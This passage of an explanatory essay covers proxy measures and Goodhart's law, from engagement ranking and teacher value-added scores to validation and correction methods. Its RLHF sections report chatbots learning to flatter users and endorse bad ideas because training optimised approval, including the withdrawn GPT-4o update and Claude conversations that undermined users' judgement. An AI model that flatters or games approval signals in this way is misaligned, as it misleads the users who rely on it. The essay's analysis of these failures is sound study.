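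Errors can push the selected cases below average only if they depend on the quality, because when they are independent, higher quality always makes it easier to pass the threshold. For example, articles might take longer to read because they are confusing. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allowed for this kind of dependence in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that it did not change the basic behaviour when both the quality and the errors had light tails, but they constructed a heavy-tailed example in which pursuing the proxy too far made the outcome worse. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection stays useful when the quality has a heavier tail than the errors, because then an extreme score usually reflects an extreme quality.

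### When people respond to the measure

So far the articles have stayed the same and the site has only chosen among them. Once writers learn that their pay depends on reading time, they may start to pad their articles. Suppose padding adds variation to the scores that is unrelated to benefit and has a variance of 2. An article that scores 4 above average now has an expected benefit of only 1, since benefit accounts for a quarter of the variance (1 out of 1 + 1 + 2). If padding also makes the articles worse, the average benefit falls too, and no correction to the scores will restore it.

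The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in 1975, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Past data had shown a fairly stable relationship between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held. After reforms in 1971, the Bank hoped to use this relationship to control the money supply, but banks began to compete for deposits in new ways and the money supply grew much faster than expected. Goodhart concluded that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...", which is the original form of *Goodhart's law*. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on audits of British universities.

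The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed *Campbell's law* in the 1970s, when writing about social programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will be subject to corruption and distort the process it is meant to monitor. In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, contractors who were paid according to pupils' test scores taught the pupils answers to questions on the test. Campbell also cited research on American police departments that judged detectives by the share of crimes they solved. Detectives offered burglars lighter punishments for confessing to other unsolved burglaries.

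Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators of school achievement under normal teaching, but lost much of their value once test scores became the goal. This is a reason to doubt a literal reading of the popular version of Goodhart's law, because a measure may become worse without becoming worthless. How much worse it becomes depends on how easily people can raise it without raising the quality it is meant to indicate.

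*Embedded Agency* lists four ways a proxy can fail, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's work. The first is the disappointment that comes with any imperfect proxy. Second, a proxy can fail at extreme values that the earlier data did not cover. Height is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled at the game. Third, someone can raise the proxy without affecting the quality, for example by wearing thick-soled shoes to measure taller. Fourth, other people may exploit the proxy for their own purposes, as players do when they lie about their height to get into the team. A coach can correct for the first problem with data on ordinary players, but cannot learn much about the other three from such data.

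### Engagement and what people want to see

Social media companies have long ranked posts mainly by predicted *engagement*, which includes actions such as liking, replying and watching a video. Engagement is a reasonable sign that a post interests someone, but people also reply to posts they hate. Suppose a site scores each post by adding the chance of a like to ten times the chance of a reply. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. An insulting political post with a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.52, so the site shows it first.

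Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the two sets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

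Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher than those in the recent set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent set's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and made readers feel worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to which tweets users said they wanted, and was misleading for political tweets.

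Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by that person's own ratings. The resulting feed contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side remained about as common as before. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of those without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

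The re-ranked feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, so a real feed based on ratings could look quite different. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The study does not show that ranking by engagement makes people more hostile in the long run. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about the other political side.

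### Time spent with a chatbot

Companies that sell chatbots can easily count minutes and messages. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of users of its chatbot Claude, gives little support for using time spent with a product as a proxy for wellbeing, although people might choose to spend time with a product because it helps them.

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use. *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that active minutes, active days and the number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of four wellbeing measures, even among the heaviest users of the main app. But people who said they used AI by choice rather than out of habit scored higher on self-knowledge (r = 0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17).

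These correlations are modest. Even for self-knowledge, the more deliberate of two random users would score higher only about 62% of the time. The contrast with minutes of use may also be partly an artefact. Users reported both their deliberate use and their self-knowledge, so those two measures can share errors, whereas the minutes came from a log.

The study was observational, so it cannot show whether deliberate use improves people's lives, whether people whose lives are going well use AI more deliberately, or whether something else explains both. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales, and only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, criticised the choice of questions and doubted the results would apply to other people. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson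 University, noted Anthropic's conflict of interest but thought the findings plausible.

Capability was the only wellbeing score that fell significantly over the six months, from 4.21 out of 5 in March to 4.12 in September, according to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). It fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found that changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the decline. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which could make them feel less capable for a while.

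AI use can affect loneliness even when the correlation between them is near zero. Suppose sociable people have more projects and so use AI more, but each hour of use leaves them slightly less time for friends. The two tendencies could cancel out in a survey. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Those who stopped for longer became slightly less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03) and spent more time with other people, even though most had used AI mainly for work and similar tasks. Some had started asking people for help instead. Participants knew how long their break was, which could have influenced their answers. But the result suggests that a company that increased use could make some people lonelier,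 even if heavy users looked no worse off in a survey.

### Combining conversations with surveys

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied emotional use of ChatGPT a year earlier, in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). To search more than 3 million conversations for it without anybody reading them, they had a language model answer questions about each one. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence or problematic use. If any of these signs were detected, narrower classifiers checked for details, such as whether the user expressed affection or the chatbot used a pet name.

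Phang and colleagues also invited users to complete a short survey, and 4,076 did. For about 400 of them, the researchers could compare survey answers with the classifiers' results. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had a larger share of conversations in which the classifiers detected affection or requests for support. This is some evidence that the classifiers detected what they were meant to, although it does not show how those users' lives were going. Emotional conversations were rare for most people and very common for a few, so an average across all users would have hidden the people most at risk.

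In a companion experiment, 981 people completed a 28-day study in which they used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Phang and colleagues randomly assigned them to a text version, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. On average, participants ended the study less lonely but less sociable. The study had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can safely be attributed to ChatGPT.

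In one study, participants who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and reported more emotional dependence. But they chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that more use necessarily harms people, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

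The classifiers also flagged more conversations among heavy users, but part of that pattern could be an artefact. In the experiment, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages at random, it will flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues recognised this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

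The studies of heavy use measured different things from Anthropic's, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Someone can become more dependent on a chatbot, or see friends less, without rating their life any lower. On this evidence, neither company should treat hours of use as a sign of benefit.

### How ratings train a chatbot

Developers have a more direct signal in people's opinions of the answers. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to give each answer a score, r, such that

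probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% if the two scores are equal and 73% if A scores 1 higher. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. These scores are two steps away from what helps people, because the reward model estimates approval, and approval is itself a proxy for benefit.

Optimising for a proxy can turn a mild human preference into a system's constant behaviour. Suppose that when two answers are equally accurate, people prefer the more flattering one 60% of the time. The flattering answer then scores about 0.41 higher in log-odds. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score would always give the flattering answer, even though people preferred the other one 40% of the time.

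Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version, with β for the strength of the penalty,

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(difference in score / β)

A chatbot that originally flattered half the time would flatter 60% of the time with β = 1, which matches the raters' preference, and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. The ratings are the same in both cases, and only the strength of the optimisation differs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that it occasionally makes enormous errors.

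### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

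OpenAI released the update after the model did well in the company's standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive numbers. Because the update combined several changes, the separate effect of the thumbs ratings cannot be determined from this episode. The episode does show that measuring users' approval in a trial is a poor way to detect that a model flatters users too much.

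Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) found that users tended to view potentially disempowering conversations favourably. It examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might undermine a user's own judgement, for example by confirming a false belief or writing a confrontational message that the user sent unchanged. The potential for severe harm of this kind appeared in 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the domain. According to The Decoder, the people affected rated potentially disempowering conversations positively at first, which is when a chatbot company normally collects ratings.

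These cases resemble the 1% of articles with large errors. They are so rare that ratings could agree well with benefit across ordinary conversations, but training a model to maximise ratings might make them much more common. The analysis is uncertain because an automated classifier judged the potential for harm, mostly without knowing what happened afterwards, and because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

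A rating of one answer also lacks information that only emerges later. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for help losing weight. Advice on diet and exercise may be reasonable, but it could be harmful if the person has a history of disordered eating. Users with and without that history might both give the answer a thumbs-up.

### The case for ratings and engagement

Despite these faults, ignoring what people click on and approve of would be a mistake. Ratings and clicks arrive immediately, cost almost nothing to collect and cover far more people than surveys do. They also give users some say in what a system does. A company that ignored them would have to rely more on its own view of what is good for people, which could be a worse guide.

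They also contain real information. Twitter's users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, even though they disliked its choice of political ones. Ratings are probably most trustworthy when users can judge the result for themselves. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula soon finds out whether it works, but someone who asks whether to leave their husband may not know for years whether the advice was good. A thumbs-down can also alert a developer to a fault without becoming part of a reward.

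The result also depends on how strongly a developer optimises for the proxy. Choosing the better-rated of two chatbot versions is much weaker selection than training one for weeks to raise its rating. But even this weaker selection can go wrong if both the training and the final comparison depend on approval, as the GPT-4o update showed.

### Other targets

One alternative is to ask people directly what they want to see, as Milli and colleagues did. Most users rarely answer such questions, so companies would have to predict the answers from other behaviour. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with people's stated preferences. Another method measures whether people come back to a site, on the theory that a return visit reflects a more considered judgement than a click. One irritating post is less likely to prompt a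 return visit than a click, but people also return out of habit. In Anthropic's survey, 38% of users said they sometimes turned to AI out of habit.

Developers can also look for a known fault and train against it. In a 2026 study of a million conversations, Anthropic found that about 6% involved requests for personal guidance, and measured how often Claude responded with excessive praise or agreement. It used the results in training Claude Opus 4.7, which flattered users half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship advice.

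A flattery score is a more specific target than general approval, but it is still a proxy. If the classifier mostly recognises compliments, a chatbot trained to lower the score could do so by dropping the obvious compliments while still agreeing with everything the user says.

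## How proxies are tested and corrected

If a score meant to measure a chatbot's flattery mostly counts compliments, the developer could discover this by having people read a few hundred of the chatbot's answers. Tests like this can reveal many faults in a proxy before anyone acts on it, and researchers can correct some of them. But every correction depends on either a better measurement of the quality for at least some cases or an assumption that researchers have to justify.

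### Eight checks on a teacher's score

Many American school districts score teachers with EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS. In simplified form, its main model assumes that

pupil's test score = district average + sum of (share of teaching × teacher's effect) + error

where the sum covers the pupil's current and earlier teachers. Jacobs and Wallach use this and similar value-added models to illustrate eight kinds of evidence about a measure.

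Tim Clifford, a teacher, scored 6 one year and 96 the next, which suggests poor *test-retest reliability*, or agreement between scores from different times. But one teacher's result could be a fluke, so a district would compare two years of scores for all its teachers. Some of the differences might reflect real changes in teaching, for example if a teacher had been ill one year.

The quickest check is *face validity*, or whether the scores look plausible. It is subjective and easy to pass. Scoring teachers on their pupils' progress sounds reasonable because pupils should learn more from better teachers, but a jump from 6 to 96 in a teacher's score looks implausible.

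*Content validity* is how well a measure covers the whole quality and leaves out everything else. A district has to say what it means by effective teaching before it can judge a measure this way. Test scores don't capture how curious a teacher makes pupils, and they include the effects of private tutoring. The form of the equation matters too. EVAAS adds up teachers' effects, so it assumes that a good algebra teacher helps a pupil by the same amount whether or not an earlier teacher taught them arithmetic well.

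To test *convergent validity*, researchers compare a proxy's scores with established measures of the same quality. The measures can disagree, as when fifth-grade teacher Sarah Wysocki received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. A new measure that always matched an old one would probably be unnecessary, so researchers don't aim for perfect agreement, but someone should be able to explain the differences.

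A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not pick up other qualities by mistake. Audrey Amrein-Beardsley and Tray Geiger found that EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white pupils, poorer pupils and English learners. Jacobs and Wallach think bias is a far more likely explanation than better teachers avoiding those schools. A district could test this by following teachers who change schools. If their scores tend to fall when they move to a poorer school and recover when they leave, the scores probably reflect the pupils more than the teaching.

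*Predictive validity* is the extent to which a score predicts outcomes that were not used to calculate it, such as whether a teacher's pupils choose to continue with the subject. *Hypothesis validity* is the extent to which scores support claims that researchers already want to test or have reason to believe, such as that teachers improve during their first few years. Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that the line between the two is blurred, and some researchers treat them as one.

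Finally, *consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the scores. Some districts used value-added scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, often without letting them contest the result. Districts need to know about such harm, whether or not it counts against the scores' validity.

### Setting the standard in advance

These checks leave room for judgement. A correlation of 0.4 with principals' reviews could look encouraging to the company that sells a score and disappointing to a teachers' union. *Construct Validity* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) proposes stating and justifying minimum and maximum values for such correlations, then keeping every candidate measure that falls within them.

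Suppose researchers want to know whether a training course improves teaching. They require a measure to correlate with classroom observations at 0.4 or more, and with pupils' family income at no more than 0.2:

| Candidate measure | Correlation with observations | Correlation with family income | Estimated effect of the course (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' progress on tests | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
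| Pupils' ratings of lessons | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Pupils' final test scores | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Final test scores agree best with the observations but fail because of their link with income. The researchers would report an effect between 0.05 and 0.20, plus a margin for sampling error. They would also publish by how much each measure passed or failed each requirement, so that readers could apply different limits.

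Reporting the range of results across all acceptable measures makes it harder for researchers to try many measures and publish only the most exciting result, though they still choose which measures to consider.

### When flawed proxies confirm each other

Two measures that share a flaw can agree very well. Imagine that two companies score the same teachers from the same tests, and that private tutoring affects both scores:

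score from company 1 = quality + tutoring + error 1

score from company 2 = quality + tutoring + error 2

Suppose two companies' scores are each the sum of quality, tutoring and an error, with variances of 1, 2 and 1. Quality, tutoring and the two errors are all unrelated. The two scores then correlate with each other at 0.75 (3/4), but each correlates with quality at only 0.5 (1/√4). A classroom observer who never sees the effects of tutoring gives ratings that consist of quality plus a separate error with a variance of 1. These ratings are the best of the three measures, correlating with quality at 0.71, but they look like the outlier because they correlate with each company's score at only 0.35.

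Anyone who trusted whichever of the three measures agreed would trust the wrong ones. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives a false sense of security. Agreement is stronger evidence when the measures are more independent. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between methods as similar as possible and validity is agreement between methods as different as possible.

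### Several qualities and several methods

Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. One of their examples came from a 1934 study of schoolchildren by Truman Kelley and A. C. Krey, which used classmates' ratings and a word-association test. These are the correlations for two of the traits:

| | Courtesy, classmates' ratings | Honesty, classmates' ratings |
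|---|---|---|
| Honesty, classmates' ratings | 0.74 | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 |

A good measure of courtesy should correlate substantially with another measure of courtesy. It should correlate less with measures of other traits, whether they use the same method or a different one. The traits should also correlate with one another in much the same pattern whichever method researchers use.

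The courtesy ratings measured courtesy poorly. They correlated at 0.13 with courtesy on the word test, slightly less than the honesty ratings did, and at 0.74 with the honesty ratings. Children probably gave high marks for everything to classmates they liked, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. In 1920 Edward Thorndike pointed to ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality that correlated at 0.63, which he thought unreasonably high.

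Part of the problem in the schoolchildren's data was random error, because the word test of courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28. Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation between the two measures of courtesy to about 0.27, but it also raises the correlation between ratings of courtesy and ratings of honesty to about 0.91. The two measures of courtesy therefore still agree much less than the ratings of two different traits do.

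In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) use several questions for each combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations after removing random error, and test whether the differences between them are significant. Some psychologists go further and fit models that split every score into a trait part and a method part, but these models often fail to give usable estimates, even on data simulated to fit them.

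It isn't always clear what counts as a method rather than a trait. A tendency to agree with every statement can distort a measure of conservatism, but a researcher studying deference would want to measure that tendency. Campbell and Fiske recognised this, and Marsh and colleagues recommend treating traits and methods as equally meaningful.

### Whether a scale works alike across groups

A measure can pass all these tests in a mixed population and still be unfair to one group. Consider pupils' ratings of the statement "My teacher explains things clearly". A simple measurement model is

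rating = starting point + slope × clarity + error

A scale has *measurement invariance* if the line relating the quality to the average score has the same starting point and slope in every group. Suppose pupils rate teachers with a local accent at 1 + 0.5 × clarity, on average, and teachers with a foreign accent at 0.5 + 0.5 × clarity. A teacher with a clarity of 6 would then receive an average of 4 with a local accent and 3.5 with a foreign one. The ratings could still rank teachers correctly within each group, but someone who compared the groups would underestimate the clarity of teachers with a foreign accent by one point relative to the others. If the slopes differed instead, the ratings would distinguish clear teachers from unclear ones better in one group than in the other.

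To test whether a scale works the same way across groups, researchers fit one model that forces its parameters to be equal across groups and another that lets them differ. If the second fits much better, the scale works differently across groups. Boeschoten and colleagues applied this test to the American hospital data from the study of the health-cost algorithm. At the same estimated level of health, white patients' costs were 21.9% higher than Black patients' (95% confidence interval: 18.7% to 25.2%). Avoidable costs, such as those of emergencies, differed much less.

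This kind of test can find a biased item only by comparing it with others. If prejudice lowered every rating of teachers with foreign accents as much as a one-point drop in clarity would, the data would look the same as if those teachers were less clear. Researchers therefore need a reason to trust at least one item, such as a check on how much the pupils understood.

### Testing a model against a forbidden outcome

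Coston has developed a test for discriminant validity that could catch some failures like that of Amazon's recruiting algorithm before anyone uses the model. The test measures how well a model predicts outcomes that developers would accept as signs of the intended quality, and compares this with how well it predicts something it should not, such as race.

The test has four steps:

1. Recalibrate the model's score separately for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose. For each one, fit the curve

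   probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

   so that the same score becomes the best available prediction of, say, passing an exam or being white.

2. For every other person in the test data, calculate how wrong each prediction was. One measure is the *log loss*, −ln(probability given to what actually happened), which is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2.

3. Compare the losses within each person. With one acceptable outcome, apply a standard signed-rank test to the differences. With several, rank the losses and check whether the forbidden outcome has a worse average rank than it would if someone had shuffled the outcomes at random.

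4. If the forbidden outcome is significantly harder to predict, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may be at fault or the sample may be too small.

Coston tried this on a model that used law school applicants' undergraduate grades and admission test scores to predict whether their first-year marks would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year marks, overall marks and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was harder to predict than all three acceptable outcomes for 45.7% of people and easier than all three for 2.4%. It failed the test for race, which was the easiest to predict for 91%. A version with training intended to remove information about race also failed. Both versions would have passed the race test without recalibration.

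The 91% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because 93% of the people in the data were white. After recalibration, even a score that contained no information would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median marks. For every white applicant, the loss would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for marks, so race would look much easier to predict. A fairer test might compare each loss with the loss from guessing the average.

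Comparing pairs of applicants gives better evidence that the model carried information about race. A randomly chosen white applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white applicant 89% of the time. A randomly chosen applicant with above-median first-year marks had a higher score than one with below-median marks only 63% of the time, although the developer had trained the model to predict those marks. These figures do not depend on how many applicants were white.

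Coston also tested the COMPAS risk score for defendants. The acceptable outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the forbidden ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass for age, though the imbalance problem may also affect that comparison, since young defendants were a minority. It narrowly missed passing for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025 after a correction for running two tests.

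Even a clear pass would have had limited meaning, because a model can predict arrests better than race even when arrests are a poor proxy for crime. The data also excluded defendants whom courts kept in jail, since they had no chance to reoffend. When a model fails repeatedly on a large sample, Coston advises developers to reconsider the label and the task instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

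### Estimating the quality from several indicators

One way to correct a proxy is to combine it with others. With three indicators, a researcher can even estimate how well each one correlates with a quality that nobody has observed. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be those correlations. If the indicators' errors are unrelated, the indicators correlate with one another at a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃, so

a₁² = (correlation of 1 and 2) × (correlation of 1 and 3) / (correlation of 2 and 3)

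Suppose pupils' progress correlates at 0.42 with classroom observations and at 0.35 with pupils' ratings, and observations and ratings correlate at 0.30. The squared correlation between pupils' progress and teaching quality is then 0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49, so the correlation is 0.7. The same method gives 0.6 for observations and 0.5 for pupils' ratings. A latent-variable model uses such estimates to give better indicators more weight.

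The calculation goes wrong when two indicators share a flaw. If observers had seen the test results before visiting, the observers' ratings might correlate with pupils' progress at 0.60 instead of 0.42. The formula would then give 0.84 for progress, 0.72 for observations and 0.42 for pupils' ratings. The model would give more weight to the two contaminated indicators and less to the independent one, and no one could detect the mistake from these three correlations alone.

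In *Achieving Fair Inference Using Error-Prone Outcomes* (2021), Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues used a latent-variable model to predict patients' health instead of their costs. They treated cost, chronic conditions, blood pressure, diabetes severity and several other records as indicators of one unobserved quality, health. They fitted the model to half of the data with race included, then predicted health for the other half with every patient's race set to the same value. This removed most of the racial gap in chronic conditions that had remained after they adjusted the cost-based score.

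The model assumes straight-line relationships, errors that follow bell curves, and indicators that are unrelated once health is taken into account. The last assumption is doubtful, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have both lower costs and fewer recorded diagnoses than an equally sick patient who goes often. The model could therefore overestimate the health of patients who rarely see a doctor.

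Giving each group its own measurement model can make predictions worse, even though it may seem fairer. In simulations by Kraus and Kern (*Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*), separate models put each group on its own scale, which erased real differences between the groups as well as differences in measurement. Predictions became worse, especially for a small minority group. A common model worked better, but it did not remove every problem in the hospital data. At the same predicted risk, Black and white patients had similar numbers of chronic conditions, but Black patients still had higher blood sugar and blood pressure.

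### Correcting many cheap scores with a few trusted ones

Sometimes researchers can measure a quality well, but only for a few cases. Suppose a district wants to know the average quality of its lessons on a scale from 0 to 100. A language model rates recordings of 10,000 lessons, and its ratings average 69. Trained observers rate another 200 lessons, chosen at random, and their ratings average 61. The model's ratings of the same 200 lessons average 68.

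Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources:

estimate = average cheap score in the large sample + average of (trusted score − cheap score) in the small sample

= 69 + (61 − 68) = 62

The small sample shows that the model rates lessons 7 points too high, so the district subtracts 7 from the model's average. The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the cheap scores / N)

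where n is the size of the small sample and N the size of the large one. Let the standard deviation be 15 for observers' ratings, 12 for the model's ratings and 8 for the differences between them:

| Method | Average quality of lessons |
|---|---|
| Language model only | 69 ± 0.2 |
| Observers only | 61 ± 2.1 |
| Both combined | 62 ± 1.1 |

The language model alone gives the most precise estimate but also the least accurate one. Observers working without the model would have to rate about 670 lessons, instead of 200, to match the precision of the combined estimate.

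A bad model does not bias the combined estimate, but it can make it less precise. If the model's ratings were unrelated to the observers', the margin would be 2.7 points, wider than with observers alone. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, addresses this with a number λ that controls how much the cheap scores count:

estimate = λ × average cheap score in the large sample + average of (trusted score − λ × cheap score) in the small sample

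With λ = 0 the district would use only the observers, and with λ = 1 it would use the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so a researcher can choose the value that gives the narrowest interval. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many trusted scores a study needs and warns that planners who treat predictions as trusted scores will recruit too few people.

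A related method, *design-based supervised learning*, allows some cases to have a higher chance of an expert check than others, as long as the researcher sets those chances. For each case the researcher calculates

corrected score = cheap score + (trusted score − cheap score) / chance of a check

if an expert checked it, and leaves the cheap score alone otherwise. A lesson that the model rates 70 and an observer rates 60, with a 1 in 50 chance of a check, gets a corrected score of −430. That number makes no sense for the lesson itself, but it stands in for about fifty similar lessons that nobody checked, and the average comes out right.

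*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists three main assumptions of the original method. The trusted cases must come from the same population as the rest, the developers must not have trained the model on the trusted cases, and the information the model needs must be available for every case. Violating the second assumption, which the paper calls double-dipping, makes the model look more accurate than it is and the confidence intervals too narrow. The first assumption is often harder to satisfy. For example, if only confident teachers let observers in, the average will be wrong with or without the model.

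These methods also correct averages and similar summaries, not individual scores. After the district subtracts 7 points from every lesson's rating, the model's rating of a single lesson will still typically be off by 8. And if the model overrates lessons by 12 points in rich schools and 2 in poor ones, subtracting 7 everywhere will leave both groups' averages off by 5. To compare the groups, the district would need enough ratings by observers in each to correct them separately.

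The trusted score is itself a proxy. If observers rate lively teachers above quiet ones who teach equally well, the corrected average will have the same bias, however precise it is.

### How Meta checks its proxies

The order of the checks matters as well as the choice of correction. Darmon and colleagues describe four stages of checks in Meta's *proxymate* software. Analysts first check whether the people with trusted measurements represent the population, then whether the proxy matches the trusted measure for individuals, then whether it gives the same overall result, and finally whether the relationship holds in other periods or experiments. Some failures have a specific correction. For example, if one type of account is too common in the sample, analysts can give it less weight. But if a proxy can't distinguish high cases from low ones, the software's advice is to replace it.

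Meta has a proxy that predicts whether customers will fail to pay, which otherwise takes at least 60 days to find out. The proxy was noisy for individual customers, but its estimates of treatment effects had the same sign as the measured effects in 23 of 27 comparisons from 22 experiments, and the two correlated at about 0.9. It was still poor at predicting the exact effect in a new experiment. Meta therefore uses it to decide whether a change helps or harms, and waits for the final data when the size of the effect matters.

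Meta tested three proxies for scams on a messaging platform and rejected all of them. Experts had classed 31.9% of the accounts they reviewed as scams, but those accounts came from a queue that overrepresented suspicious ones. Reweighting the sample to represent the whole platform lowered the figure to 3.0%, though this estimate depended heavily on a few accounts. A prediction-powered correction without the reweighting gave 10.7%. After reweighting, the proxies, two of which were based on language models, caught only 17% to 32% of scams.

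This evidence comes from a company's reports about its own work, and Darmon and colleagues altered the figures for confidentiality while keeping their general pattern. The scam case still shows how a respectable method can produce a wrong answer when its first assumption fails. Darmon and colleagues also prove that correcting an already adequate proxy increases the expected error, so it is not safe to apply a correction just in case.

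### Reporting less, or not predicting at all

Researchers cannot validate every measure against a better one, because the better one needs validating too. Dell and Rambachan instead suggest that researchers explain how they built their comparison measures, include at least a few that are widely accepted and rely on a different method, and mark the rest as exploratory. They consider a few well-measured checks more informative than many poorly justified ones.

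Good documentation would let an outsider repeat this reasoning. For a teacher score, it would state what the district means by effective teaching, which tests the score uses, who rated the comparison lessons and how the district chose them. It would also give the results for each group of schools, list the measures the developers tried and dropped, and name the decisions they had tested the score for. Flake and Fried's six questions cover part of this for questionnaires, and Li and colleagues' protocol does something similar for text-based measures.

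If the evidence supports only part of a claim, the simplest remedy is often to claim less. A district could report "pupils' progress on the state maths test" instead of "teacher effectiveness", and a court form could use "risk of arrest" instead of "risk of reoffending". With a narrower name, a judge or principal can see what the score leaves out, although the score itself is no better. The district could also use only averages over many teachers, for example to evaluate a training course, and keep individual scores out of pay decisions.

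Sometimes it is better not to produce a score. Jacobs and Wallach argue against using measurements when the consequences would compromise values people want to uphold. They are also wary of guessing people's race or gender from other data, even to check whether a system is fair, because the guesses can themselves cause harm. A developer has an especially strong reason not to produce a score when the label is doubtful, no trusted measurement is possible and someone could lose their job or freedom because of a mistake.

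A district that stops using teacher scores still has to choose whom to promote, and a principal's opinion is also a proxy, subject to halo effects. To test this proxy, the district could have two principals rate the same lessons separately and check whether their ratings depend on a teacher's accent.
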